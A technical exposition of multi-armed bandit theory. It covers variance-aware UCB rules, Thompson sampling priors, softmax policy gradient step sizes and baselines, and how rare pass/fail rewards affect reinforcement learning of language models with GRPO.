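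Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, gave up logarithmic regret to make very bad runs extremely rare. Their algorithm explores more than the usual UCB rule at the beginning of the run and less towards the end. The probability that its regret exceeds x is at most about exp(−cx/√(KT)) for some constant c. In the worst case, its expected regret is still of order √(KT) up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible, but on easier problems an ordinary UCB rule would have much lower regret. They proved that no algorithm whose expected regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every problem can make bad runs that rare.

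### Assuming too much noise

An operator who knows that rewards lie between 0 and 1 can avoid underestimating the noise by assuming the largest possible value, σ = 1/2. For the shop, this overstates the variance by a factor of about five. The standard UCB rule for such rewards has a bonus of √(2 ln(t)/n), which corresponds to σ = 1 in the Gaussian formula, an even larger overestimate.

*Variance-aware* rules estimate each arm's variance V from its own rewards. The best known is UCB-V, which Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári analysed in *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits* (2009). In its usual form, its bonus is

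√(2V ln(t)/n) + 3b ln(t)/n,

where b is the range of the rewards. (This b has nothing to do with the extra exploration above.) The first term is the Gaussian bonus with the estimated variance. The second guards against a variance estimate that is too low, such as the estimate of zero for an arm whose first rewards are all 0.

The second term shrinks faster than the first, so it matters mainly early on. In round one million, for an arm with a variance of 0.098, it is larger than the first term until the arm has about 630 samples. After 100,000 samples, the whole bonus is about 0.0056, compared with 0.0166 for standard UCB. The regret of UCB-V is at most of order (σ₀²/Δ + b) ln(T) for each worse arm, so estimating the variance adds a term of order b ln(T), which doesn't grow as the gap shrinks.

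UCB-Tuned, an older rule, has the bonus

√((ln(t)/n) · min(1/4, V + √(2 ln(t)/n))),

where 1/4 is the largest variance a reward between 0 and 1 can have. It performs well in simulations, but the paper that introduced it did not prove a bound on its regret.

*A Framework for Fair Evaluation of Variance-Aware Bandit Algorithms* (Wolf, 2025) compares these rules on two arms with rewards of 0 or 1, in 100 runs of a million rounds each. The table shows the average regret for an easy problem and a hard one.

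| Rule | Means 0.80 and 0.90 | Means 0.89 and 0.895 |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 238 | 1,173 |
| UCB-V | 110 | 368 |
| UCB-Tuned | 31 | 226 |
| Test each arm 10,000 times, then commit | 1,000 | 171 |

In the hard problem, where the noise-to-gap ratio is about 62, standard UCB chose the worse arm in 23% of rounds, compared with 4.5% for UCB-Tuned. Standard UCB used a variance about ten times the true one, so it would have needed a much longer run to settle on the better arm.

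Testing and then committing had the lowest regret in the hard problem, but only with a well-chosen trial size. With ten samples per arm, the regret was 2,150, not much better than the 2,500 from choosing at random. The regret of 171 is surprisingly low, because a learner that permanently commits after 10,000 samples per arm would pick the worse arm in about 13% of runs, for an expected regret of about 670. Wolf's program may have kept updating the averages after the trial, which would let it correct some early mistakes.

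Wolf concludes that variance-aware rules are most useful when the gap is small and the noise is high. The experiments support the claim about small gaps but can't test the one about noise, because the variances in the "low-variance" and "high-variance" problems differed by only about 4%. A hundred runs are also too few to show how often UCB-Tuned fails badly. Its average regret was low, but it could still fail in one run in a thousand, and each failure could increase regret by as much as 5,000.

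### What it costs not to know the noise level

For Gaussian rewards, the exact cost of an unknown variance follows from the KL divergence. A learner that knows the variance gains Δ²/(2σ₀²) of evidence from each sample against the possibility that a worse arm is really the best. If the variance is unknown, the arm could have both a higher mean and a higher variance, which would make the observed low rewards less surprising. The alternative that fits best has variance σ₀² + Δ², and each sample then provides only

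½ ln(1 + Δ²/σ₀²)

of evidence. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the factor by which the minimum number of samples increases. The increase is 0.5% if the gap is a tenth of the noise level and 44% if the two are equal. As with a fixed budget, not knowing the variance therefore costs least where the gap is small compared with the noise.

*Normal Bandits of Unknown Means and Variances* (2015) describes a simple rule that reaches this minimum on long runs. With S as the sample standard deviation, its bonus for an arm with n samples is

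S√(t^(2/(n − 2)) − 1).

For large n, this bonus is almost the same as the usual S√(2 ln(t)/n), but it is much larger for small n, when S may be far too low. In round 1,000, it is 5% larger than the usual bonus after 100 samples and 83% larger after ten. After three samples, it is 1,000 times S.

The logarithmic regret of this rule doesn't contradict the impossibility result of Ashutosh and colleagues, because very rare rewards can't account for a large part of a Gaussian arm's mean. The learner can therefore estimate how noisy the arm is from its ordinary rewards. It doesn't need to know the variance, but it does need to know something about the shape of the distribution.

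Not knowing the variances also adds few samples in best-arm identification. *Dealing with Unknown Variances in Best-Arm Identification* (Jourdan, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2022) compares the lower bounds for known and unknown variances. The bound for unknown variances is at most d/ln(1 + d) times as high, where d is the largest value of Δᵢ²/σ₀² among the worse arms and σ₀² is the smaller of the variances of arm i and the best arm. With two arms, σ₀ = 1, a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound rises from 2,120 samples by about three. Jourdan and colleagues found problems where the ratio between the two bounds is very large, but they conjecture that these are always easy problems that need few samples.

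The stopping rule needs more care, because a learner that puts the sample variance into a rule designed for a known variance may stop too early if the first few rewards happen to be close together. Jourdan and colleagues derived time-uniform limits that remain δ-correct when the variance is unknown. They compared putting the sample variance into the old evidence formula with using the new formula, which contains the logarithm. Both approaches needed similar numbers of samples in the experiments, but only the second provably reaches the lower bound as δ approaches 0.

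Lu, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Variance-Dependent Best Arm Identification*, found that if the learner knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, each arm requires on the order of (σᵢ²/Δᵢ² + 1/Δᵢ) ln(1/δ) samples, where σᵢ² is its variance. The additional term, 1/Δᵢ, remains even for an arm without any noise. An arm that has given only rewards of 0 could still give a reward of 1 with a probability slightly above Δᵢ, and it takes about 1/Δᵢ samples to rule this out. For the shop, the first term is about 12,000 and the second is 500.

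### Choosing a prior for Thompson sampling

When the variance σ² is unknown, Thompson sampling needs a prior for it. In *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* (2013), Honda and Takemura proved that with a prior proportional to (σ²)^(−1−α), Thompson sampling reaches the lowest possible regret on long runs if α is below 0. The uniform prior on the variance (α = −1) therefore achieves this, but two standard "non-informative" priors, the reference prior (α = 0) and the Jeffreys prior (α = 1/2), do not.

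The choice of prior matters because it changes how much probability the learner gives to extreme values. After n rewards, the learner's belief about an arm's mean follows a Student t distribution with n + 2α − 1 degrees of freedom, and fewer degrees of freedom make extreme values more likely. Suppose an arm's first five rewards average five sample standard deviations below the other arm's known mean. The learner then draws a value above the other arm's mean about 1% of the time with the uniform prior, but only 0.03% of the time with the reference prior. If the first arm is actually better, the learner therefore takes far longer to find out with the reference prior.

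Bubeck and Liu (2013) proved in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* that, for any prior, the regret of Thompson sampling is at most 14√(KT). This does not contradict the previous point, because the regret is averaged over problems drawn from that same prior. The bound therefore gives little information about a particular problem that is unlikely under the prior.

An informative prior can help if it is accurate. VarTS, Saha and Kveton's algorithm, starts with a prior for each arm's mean and variance. In each round, it draws a variance from its current beliefs, then draws a mean given that variance. With 32 arms and 2,000 rounds, its regret was at most a third of any other method's for rewards of 0 or 1, and at most half for Gaussian rewards. However, VarTS received the true prior or an estimate of it, and the other methods did not. On ten Gaussian arms, UCB-Tuned,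 which uses no prior, did slightly better than VarTS.

### Rewards with rare extreme values

Some rewards, such as insurance losses or the income from a single customer, can be so extreme that their variance is infinite or dominated by a few cases. The ordinary average then converges slowly, since a single reward can shift it a lot. Two alternatives are more robust. A *truncated mean* discards or counts as zero any reward whose size exceeds a threshold, which rises as samples accumulate. *Median of means* divides the rewards into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages, so one extreme reward can distort only one group's average.

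If the variance is finite and the learner knows a bound on it, a UCB rule based on either estimate has logarithmic regret of the same order as in the Gaussian case. If the variance is infinite, the learner needs more samples. Suppose the learner knows only that the average of |X|^(1+ε) is at most u, for some ε between 0 and 1. The number of samples per worse arm then grows as Δ^(−(1+ε)/ε) as the gap Δ shrinks. Halving the gap multiplies the samples by four when ε = 1, as in the finite-variance case, and by eight when ε = 1/2.

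The learner usually doesn't know ε or u. According to *Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026), a series of small rewards can then mean either that the arm is poor or that it is excellent but its large rewards haven't appeared yet. For example, an arm that gives a reward of 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and nothing otherwise has a mean of 1, but its first 100 rewards are all zero in about 90% of runs. The sample variance is then also zero, so a variance-aware bonus without a correction would be zero too.

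Do and Nguyen identified a condition on the best arm that allows a learner to adapt. If a set of rewards has a small total probability p, the learner has typically not seen any of them after about 1/p samples, and its average is too low by the amount they contribute to the mean. The condition requires this missing amount to be at most a fixed multiple of the standard error of the rewards the learner has seen. A bonus based on the spread of the observed rewards can then cover it. Pareto distributions, a standard model for incomes and insurance losses, satisfy the condition if their mean is finite, but the arm that gives 1,000 does not.

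Under this condition, their algorithm VT-UCB has logarithmic regret even if the arms' variances are infinite. It calculates each arm's average after discarding a fixed number of rewards furthest from the median of a separate pilot sample. The operator must supply the constants in the condition, and no algorithm can have logarithmic regret on all such problems without knowing them. Conversely, Do and Nguyen proved that if an algorithm explores at most a fixed multiple of the amount needed when the variance is known, its regret grows as a power of T whenever the best arm violates the corresponding condition.

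VT-UCB is hard to use on short runs. With 10,000 rounds and a typical setting of its constants, it samples every arm about 2,070 times before it starts to choose between them. If an operator can cap the rewards, UCB-V is a simpler option, but the cap changes the arms' means. In the example above, a cap of 100 would reduce the mean of the first arm from 1 to 0.1, which would make it look worse than an arm whose reward is always 0.5.

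## Choosing the step size in policy gradient learning

*Policy gradient* learning keeps one adjustable number for each arm, converts these numbers into probabilities of choosing the arms, and changes them a little after every reward. Unlike the UCB rule and Thompson sampling, it keeps no record of each arm's rewards and assumes no noise level. The size of each change depends on the *step size*, which therefore also controls exploration. If the step size is too large for the gap and the noise, the learner can commit to a worse arm after a few lucky rewards.

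### How a lucky reward feeds on itself

In the *softmax* version, each arm a has a parameter θ(a), which starts at 0. The learner chooses arm a with probability

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / (exp(θ(1)) + … + exp(θ(K))).

After choosing arm a and receiving reward Y, the learner adds η(1 − π(a))Y to θ(a) and subtracts ηπ(b)Y from θ(b) for every other arm b, where η is the step size. On average, each θ(a) changes by ηπ(a)(μ(a) − V) per round, where V is the expected reward under the current probabilities. This change is η times the gradient of V with respect to θ(a), which gives the method its name.

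Suppose two arms start with equal probabilities, and the learner receives a reward of 2 from the worse one. With η = 1, this raises the worse arm's probability from 50% to 88%, while with η = 0.05 it raises it only to 52.5%. After the larger step, the learner samples the better arm in only 12% of rounds, so evidence in its favour arrives more slowly. Every positive reward from the worse arm also raises that arm's probability further, because the update doesn't compare the reward with what the other arm would have given.

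With two arms, the better arm's parameter still rises by ηΔπ(1 − π) per round on average, where π is the probability of choosing that arm. This increase is about 25 times smaller when π is 1% than when it is 50%, so a learner that has come to favour the worse arm recovers slowly.

### The threshold for two arms

With two arms, only the difference between the parameters matters. It is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better arm, and it moves like a random walk. Its average rise per round is 2ηΔπ(1 − π), and the variance of each move is about 4η²σ²π(1 − π). The factor π(1 − π) appears in both, so it changes the speed of the walk but not the chance of reaching a particular low point. For a walk with average rise m and variance v per step, the chance of ever falling to −z is about exp(−2mz/v), which here equals exp(−zΔ/(ησ²)). When the difference is −z, the better arm's probability is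 about e^(−z). The chance that this probability ever falls as low as q is therefore about

q^a, where a = Δ/(ησ²).

A learner that chooses the better arm with probability 1/T typically goes about T rounds without choosing it and loses about ΔT. This happens with probability about T^(−a), so it adds about T^(1−a) to the expected regret. The addition is negligible on long runs if a is greater than 1, but regret grows as a power of T if a is less than 1. Keeping a above 1 requires a step size below Δ/σ². The chance of failure followed a similar power law for a UCB learner that assumed the wrong noise level.

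Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proved a precise bound. He replaced the separate rounds with a continuous random process that has the same average drift and reward noise. For two Gaussian arms and a greater than 1, regret over T rounds is at most

(1/(2η))·ln(1 + 2(a + 1)TΔ²/(a²σ²)) + a²σ²/(2(a − 1)Δ).

With Δ = 0.1, σ = 1, η = 0.05 and a million rounds, a is 2. The first term is 10 × ln(15,001), or about 96, and the second is 20, so the bound is about 116. This is less than half the Lai–Robbins minimum of 276, which applies when the gap is unknown. The minimum for a known gap is 69.

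The table shows how the bound and the risk depend on the step size in this example.

| Step size η | Chance that the better arm's probability ever falls to 1% | Bound on regret over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | negligible | 440 |
| 0.05 | 0.01% | 116 |
| 0.09 | 0.6% | 114 |
| 0.2 | 10% | none; regret grows roughly as T^0.5 |
| 0.5 | 40% | none; regret grows roughly as T^0.8 |

Steps that are too small lose reward because the probabilities hardly move, but the loss is limited. The threshold is inversely proportional to the square of the noise level σ. If σ were 2, the threshold would fall from 0.1 to 0.025, and a step size of 0.05 would be twice the threshold.

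*Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proves similar results for the ordinary algorithm, which works in separate rounds. For rewards between −1 and 1, regret is logarithmic if η is slightly below Δ. If η is slightly above Δ, on some problems regret grows at least as fast as about T^(1 − Δ/η). In the paper's example, the better arm gives a reward of 1 or −1 with a mean of Δ, and the other arm always gives 0. With Δ = 0.1, η = 0.2 and 10,000 rounds, roughly 230 pulls of the better arm that average −0.1 instead of 0.1 are enough to push the probability of choosing it below 1 in 10,000. The chance of such a run of pulls is on the order of 1%.

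They also simulated this kind of problem, with both arms paying 1 or −1, in 10,000 runs of 20,000 rounds. The share of runs with more regret than choosing at random was 0.06% at η = Δ/2, 0.5% at η = Δ, 3.6% at η = 2Δ and 15.5% at η = 5Δ. In runs of ordinary length, this share therefore rises gradually rather than jumping at the threshold, and a step size equal to the gap worked well.

### Setting the step size in practice

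In separate rounds, the variance of each update depends on the average squared reward, s², rather than on σ². The mean reward contributes to this variance as well as the noise, because a learner that chooses arms at random updates its parameters at random even if every reward is the same. Baudry and colleagues showed that, for rewards between −1 and 1, η can be as large as about Δ/s² if s² also bounds the average of every higher power of the reward.

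For the shop, s² is 0.052, the better button's sales rate, so the threshold is about 0.038. Someone who knows only the range of the rewards would have to keep η below 0.002. With η = 0.02, the bound of Baudry and colleagues limits the shop's regret to about 173 sales over a million visitors. With η = 0.001, the bound exceeds the 1,000 sales that the shop would lose by choosing at random.

Averaging each update over N rewards divides the update's variance by N. By the same rough calculation, the step size can then be N times as large, but the learner still uses the same number of samples to move the parameters a given distance.

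If the gap is unknown, a two-arm learner can set η = √(ln(T)/T), which keeps regret at most of order √(T ln T) for any gap. For a million rounds, η is 0.0037. In the earlier example with Δ = 0.1, this choice raises Lattimore's bound from 116 to about 1,030. Baudry and colleagues recommend a larger step only if the operator has a reliable lower limit for the gap.

### Many arms and the random winner

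With more than two arms, a step size below the gap may be far too large. Lattimore constructed a problem with two good arms, whose means are 1 and 1 − Δ, and many bad arms with a mean of 0. Both good arms have means far above the learner's initial average reward, so both their parameters rise. But an arm's parameter rises in proportion to its probability, so if one good arm gets slightly ahead, its parameter rises faster and its lead grows. At this stage, the rewards distinguish the good arms from the bad ones but give little information about which good arm is better.

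While the difference between the two good arms' parameters is small, it follows a Gaussian distribution with

mean 2Δ(e^(s/2) − 1) and variance η(e^s − 1),

where s measures how far the learner has got in abandoning the bad arms, and σ = 1. The part of the lead due to the true gap and the part due to noise grow at the same exponential rate, and their ratio approaches 2Δ/√η. The chance that the worse of the two arms gets ahead is therefore about Φ(−2Δ/√η). With Δ = 0.1, it is 19% for η = 0.05, the step size that worked well with two arms. It falls to 2.3% for η = Δ² = 0.01 and to 0.003% for η = 0.0025. With a gap of 0.002 and η = 0.001, it is 45%, and the choice is close to a coin toss.

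By the time the bad arms have negligible probability, one good arm has almost all the probability. The learner then faces a two-arm problem with very unequal starting probabilities. Lattimore proved that if η is at least a constant times Δ², but no more than a constant divided by K, expected regret grows in proportion to T. This result requires the number of arms to grow only with ln(T/Δ). His simulations of the ordinary algorithm showed the same concentration on one good arm, but it did not seem to occur with only three arms.

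*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes the same reinforcement between two arms with equal means, where the average update always widens the leading arm's lead. This does not reduce reward when the means are equal, but if they differ even slightly, the lost reward can be large over a long run.

Baudry and colleagues had found a different reason for smaller steps when there are many arms. The update for the best arm is the same whether the alternative is one arm or a mixture of many identical arms. Its probability therefore rises just as fast when there are many worse arms, which leaves fewer samples for each of them. They proved that η must shrink at least as fast as 1/K to guarantee logarithmic regret indefinitely, and conjectured that the threshold is about 2Δ/K. They also proved logarithmic regret for η just below 2Δ/(K + 2) when all the worse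 arms have the same gap.

Their ten-arm simulation resembled Lattimore's construction, with one arm 0.1 behind the best and eight arms far worse. Step sizes up to 2Δ/K gave logarithmic regret, while about 30% of runs failed at 5Δ. This is only weak evidence for the conjecture, because 2Δ/K is 0.02 in that problem and Δ² is 0.01, which are too close for the experiment to distinguish. With 20 arms and a gap of 0.001, 2Δ/K is 100 times Δ². Lattimore's theorem implies that the conjectured step size is too large for small enough gaps, at least in continuous time.

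Lattimore proved that if the step size η is at most Δ²/(8 ln(2T²)), regret is at most of order K ln(K) ln(T)/η. This bound is weak for runs of ordinary length. With ten arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, η can be at most about 0.00004, and the bound exceeds 7 million even with a hidden constant of 1. If the worst arm has a gap of 1, regret in this example cannot exceed 1 million.

*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) extends this result to separate rounds for rewards between 0 and 1. The condition becomes η ≤ Δ²/(120 Δ_max ln(TK)), where Δ_max is the largest gap. Lattimore has not proved the matching lower bound for this setting, but expects that the dependence on Δ² can't be improved there either.

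A learner could take larger steps once the best arm is safely ahead. But the best arm is unknown, so the learner can't observe when this happens. An operator would have to predict the timing from how runs typically go.

### Converging eventually

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2024) proved in *Small steps no more* that softmax policy gradient finds the best arm with probability 1 for any constant step size. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that no two arms have equal means. It applies only in the limit and gives no time by which the learner will have succeeded, so it does not rule out regret that grows in proportion to T over a finite run.

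The proof uses the factor 1 − π(a) in the update, which makes further rewards from an arm change its parameter less as the learner becomes more certain of that arm. The total probability of the other arms then falls no faster than about 1/t after t rounds. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, the learner is certain to choose another arm at some point. The proof uses this to show that the learner must sample the best arm infinitely often and eventually favour it.

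The wait can be extremely long. Suppose two arms start with equal probabilities, η is 10, and the learner first chooses the worse arm, which always gives a reward of 1. After that single reward, the better arm's probability falls to about 1 in 22,000. It then continues to fall, and the learner has about a 71% chance of choosing only the worse arm for the rest of a million rounds. In that case, the better arm's mean makes no difference, because the learner never samples it.

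In simulations by Mei, Dai and colleagues, four Gaussian arms had means of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 and a noise level of 0.1. All ten runs succeeded with η = 1 and with η = 10. After a million rounds, one run in ten was still stuck with η = 100, and three in ten with η = 1,000. The noise was smaller than the gap of 0.15, and Δ/s² was about 3. A problem with a noise-to-gap ratio of 100 would leave far less room for large step sizes. Runs that were not stuck improved faster at the larger step sizes, which is another reason to consider raising the step size during a run.

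A poor starting point also causes long delays at small step sizes. Mei, Zhong and colleagues proved that on some problems the learner makes almost no progress for a time inversely proportional to the best arm's initial probability. Starting from equal probabilities avoids this at first, but Lattimore's construction shows how a learner can still reach such a point later.

### Baselines and early commitment

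Practitioners usually subtract a *baseline* b from every reward Y before computing the update. This doesn't change the average update, because the effect of b averages to zero over the learner's random choice of arm, but it can greatly reduce the update's variance. If two arms have means near 10, a gap of 0.1 and a noise level of 1, the average squared reward is about 101, so the rough threshold for η is 0.001. With a baseline of 10, the average squared reward is about 1 and the threshold is about 0.1.

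The baseline also determines whether a reward raises or lowers the probability of the arm just sampled. If the baseline is below most rewards, most samples make the learner more likely to repeat its choice, whether it was good or bad. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this *committal* behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction*. A baseline above most rewards usually makes the learner less likely to repeat its choice, which can slow learning but makes the learner less likely to get stuck.

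Chung and colleagues tested this with *natural policy gradient*, a variant that divides each change by the probability of the chosen arm, so its steps don't shrink as the learner becomes certain. Without a baseline, if the learner keeps sampling one arm, the other arms' probabilities fall exponentially. The sum of those probabilities over all future rounds is finite, so there is a positive chance that the learner never samples another arm. In a test with a baseline of −1 and two arms whose rewards were always 1 and 0, 5% to 22% of runs settled on the arm with reward 0, depending on the step size.

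The baseline that minimises variance can still lead the learner to favour a suboptimal arm. For natural policy gradient, this baseline is an average of the arms' rewards weighted by the inverse of each arm's probability, so the arms the learner seldom chooses count most. Suppose three arms always pay 1, 0.7 and 0, and the learner currently chooses them with probabilities 5%, 94% and 1%. The minimum-variance baseline is about 0.17, because the worst arm has the largest weight. The second arm pays 0.7, well above the baseline, so each sample of it makes the learner even more likely to choose it.

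Chung and colleagues proved that, on a three-armed bandit where the best arm gives a reward of 1 and the others at most 0.7, the minimum-variance baseline leaves the learner on a worse arm with positive probability. With a baseline between 0.7 and 1, every sample raises the best arm's probability, because only the best arm's reward exceeds the baseline. The learner then always converges to the best arm, despite the larger variance. In simulations, they shifted the minimum-variance baseline up or down by 0.5, which gives the same variance either way. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best arm, but some with the lower one did not.

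An operator can't set a baseline between the two best means without knowing them. A common substitute is the expected reward under the current probabilities, known as the *value baseline*. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, proved that natural policy gradient with this baseline converges to the best arm with probability 1. When one arm has nearly all the probability, the expected reward nearly equals that arm's mean, so pulling that arm produces only small steps. The probability of the other arms then falls no faster than about 1/t, as in ordinary policy gradient. The variance is unbounded with or without the baseline, so reduced variance can't explain the improvement.

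Their theorem requires the exact expected reward, and with noisy rewards it also needs a step size that depends on the true means. Even then, the learner can take very long to leave a suboptimal arm. In one simulation, the two best of 20 arms had means of about 0.97 and 0.95, the best arm's noise level was 3, and the second-best arm started with a probability of 88%. The learner took about 8 million rounds to leave the second-best arm. An experimenter could distinguish two arms with this gap and noise level, at a 5% error rate, using about 122,000 samples of each.

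A baseline estimated from past rewards can also hurt performance. Mei, Zhong and colleagues ran ordinary policy gradient on ten arms with σ = 1, starting with a probability of only 2% or 3% on the best arm. Using the average of all past rewards as a baseline worked worse than using no baseline. The learner had mostly sampled a worse arm, so the average was close to that arm's mean. When the learner sampled the best arm, the reward was on average only slightly above the baseline, and the arm's parameter rose less than it would have without a baseline.

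A more direct remedy is to give every arm a minimum probability and correct for the changed sampling by dividing each reward by the probability actually used. Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient then converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline, as long as the minimum falls more slowly than 1/√t. The extra exploration increases regret. With two arms and a gap of 0.1, a constant minimum of 1% adds about 1,000 over a million rounds. *Entropy regularisation*, which adds a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, also prevents them from concentrating on one arm too early, but it can keep them from ever concentrating fully on the best arm.

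### What carries over to large neural networks

In a neural network, the probabilities of all actions depend on shared weights, so a reward for one action can raise or lower the probability of others, including actions the learner has never tried. The learner also faces many situations instead of one. The thresholds for η above assume a separate parameter for each arm, so we can't use them to tell whether a network's learning rate is safe.

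The guarantee of eventual convergence doesn't carry over either. Mei, Dai and colleagues state that their bandit analysis does not immediately extend to general reinforcement learning, and they leave methods that share parameters between actions to future work. A network that has stopped trying a good action may never return to it, however long it trains.

Early commitment also happens outside bandits. Chung and colleagues found it in a simulated grid of four rooms, where the learner had to pass rooms with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 to reach one worth 1. With lower baselines, the learner's choices became predictable sooner and it tended to settle on worse routes. With the lowest, it eventually reached no goal. Higher baselines gave better results, although the learner didn't fully converge to the best route. The experiment calculated the value of every action exactly, so early commitment can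 happen even without noisy rewards.

The baseline should be chosen as carefully as the step size, including when training language models, where it is often the average reward across several attempts at the same task. A smaller learning rate, a larger batch or a minimum amount of exploration should each reduce the risk of committing too early to one action, but the bandit results don't show by how much in a neural network.

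## Learning from rare rewards

Many reinforcement-learning systems learn from rewards of 1 or 0. For example, a language model gets 1 if its program passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The *pass rate*, p, is the probability that one attempt at a task earns a 1. When p is close to 0, nearly every attempt earns a 0, so the learner has little information to distinguish a better approach from a worse one.

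### Why a low pass rate means high noise

A pass/fail reward has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 1%. Rare rewards therefore vary less, but the gap between arms usually shrinks faster than the standard deviation. Suppose one approach succeeds 20% more often than another. If their pass rates are 60% and 50%, the gap is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 5 times as large. If they are 1.2% and 1%, the gap is 0.002 and the standard deviation is about 50 times as large.

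When the two arms have different variances, the earlier formula for the samples per arm becomes

n = z²[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/Δ².

At a 5% error rate, it takes about 133 samples per arm to tell a 50% success rate from 60%, about 14,700 to tell 1% from 1.2%, and about 149,000 to tell 0.1% from 0.12%. In both of the rarer cases, the worse arm produces about 150 successes, so someone planning such a comparison can plan around the number of successes instead of attempts.

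Rare rewards are sometimes larger to make up for their rarity, which makes the variance large in absolute terms too. The earlier arm that pays 1,000 with probability 1/1,000, for example, has a variance of 999. *Best arm identification in rare events* (2023) studies arms of this kind. Its approximate version of Track-and-Stop ran 6 to 12 times faster than the original but needed 1% to 13% more samples.

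### Tasks with many steps

Some tasks involve a series of choices, such as searching several web pages before answering a question. Each action then has its own gap in each situation, or *state*. This gap is the expected total reward the learner loses by taking that action once instead of the best one, then choosing optimally afterwards. The noise includes chance in all later steps, so a good early choice can still end in failure.

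Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, studied tasks with H steps and a total reward of at most H. They proved a lower bound on regret over K attempts that has the same form as the Lai–Robbins bound, up to constants. It is the sum, over all worse actions in all states, of

V ln(K)/Δ,

where Δ is the action's gap and V is a variance of at most H². An existing algorithm matches this sum up to logarithmic factors, though its bound has further terms.

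V is the largest total variance the learner can expect in an attempt that passes through a particular state, even if it rarely reaches that state. V includes rarely reached states because the learner has to test the worse actions there about as many times as in other states. If only one attempt in 100 reaches a state, those tests take 100 times as many attempts as they would if every attempt reached it.

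*Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) gives an upper bound of a similar form, with a separate variance for each state. This form requires independent losses that are uncorrelated across steps, and without that condition the bound is H times larger.

Zhang, Xue and Zheng (2026), in *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a learner that stores a value for each action in each state but no model of how the environment works. Its exploration bonus resembles that of UCB-V. In the worst case, the learner's regret bound grows as H⁵/Δ for each suboptimal action, compared with H²/Δ in the bounds of Chen, Zhou and colleagues. In a deterministic environment, the bound grows only as 1/Δ^(1/3) as the smallest gap shrinks.

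These results apply to problems small enough for a table of states and actions. For problems where expected rewards and transitions are linear in d features, *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that every algorithm has regret of at least order dH³ ln(K)/Δ on some problem, where Δ is the smallest gap. At a fixed gap, doubling the number of steps H multiplies this bound by eight.

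Long tasks also make rewards rarer. If a task has ten independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and only a fully correct attempt earns the reward, the pass rate is about 0.1%. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) analyses the policy gradient for such tasks. With n independent steps that each succeed with probability p, the signal-to-noise ratio of the update from one attempt falls as p^(n/2), the square root of the pass rate. Averaging N attempts raises the ratio by a factor of √N, so the number of attempts needed for a usable update is inversely proportional to the pass rate. When each step has a 50% chance of success, going from ten steps to twenty raises that number from the order of a thousand to the order of a million.

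### Scoring attempts against their group

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is a policy gradient method that developers widely use to train language models. For each task, the model makes G attempts, and attempt i with reward rᵢ gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average)/(group standard deviation).

The update raises the probability of attempts with positive scores and lowers that of attempts with negative ones. GRPO uses the group average as the baseline, so it doesn't need a second network to predict rewards.

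If all G attempts at a task succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the pass rate. With a pass rate of 10% and eight attempts, the probability is 43%.

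| Pass rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | G = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% | about 0 |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% | 77% |

Bansal and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to rewrite search queries, using groups of eight attempts per query. In 18% of groups, all eight attempts failed. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at many points in training and found a correlation of −0.86 between performance and the share of tasks with no correct attempt. This doesn't show that having no correct attempts causes poor performance, because a weaker model also fails more tasks.

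A group with a single success does produce an update, but a noisy one. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, showed that, ignoring GRPO's limits on the size of each change, the update is proportional to the difference between two averages. One is the average direction that would make the successful attempts more likely, and the other is the same for the failed attempts. With k successes, the squared ratio of signal to noise is

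D²/(v₁/k + v₀/(G − k)),

where D is the distance between the two true averages and v₁ and v₀ are the variances of the directions among successes and failures. When k is 1, nothing averages out the peculiarities of the one successful attempt. If v₁ = v₀ and G = 8, the squared ratio is 2.3 times as high with four successes as with one.

GRPO also gives a lone success in a group of G attempts a large weight, √(G − 1), which is 3.87 for 16 attempts, compared with 1 when half the group succeeds. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) note in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a lucky guess gets the same weight as sound reasoning. They estimated that random answers to a commonly used set of mathematics problems would be right about 1.5% of the time on average, with a rate of 5% where the answer is a small whole number and zero for many other types. Lucky guesses are negligible if the model solves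 half the problems by reasoning, but they could account for most of its successes if it solves only 1% that way.

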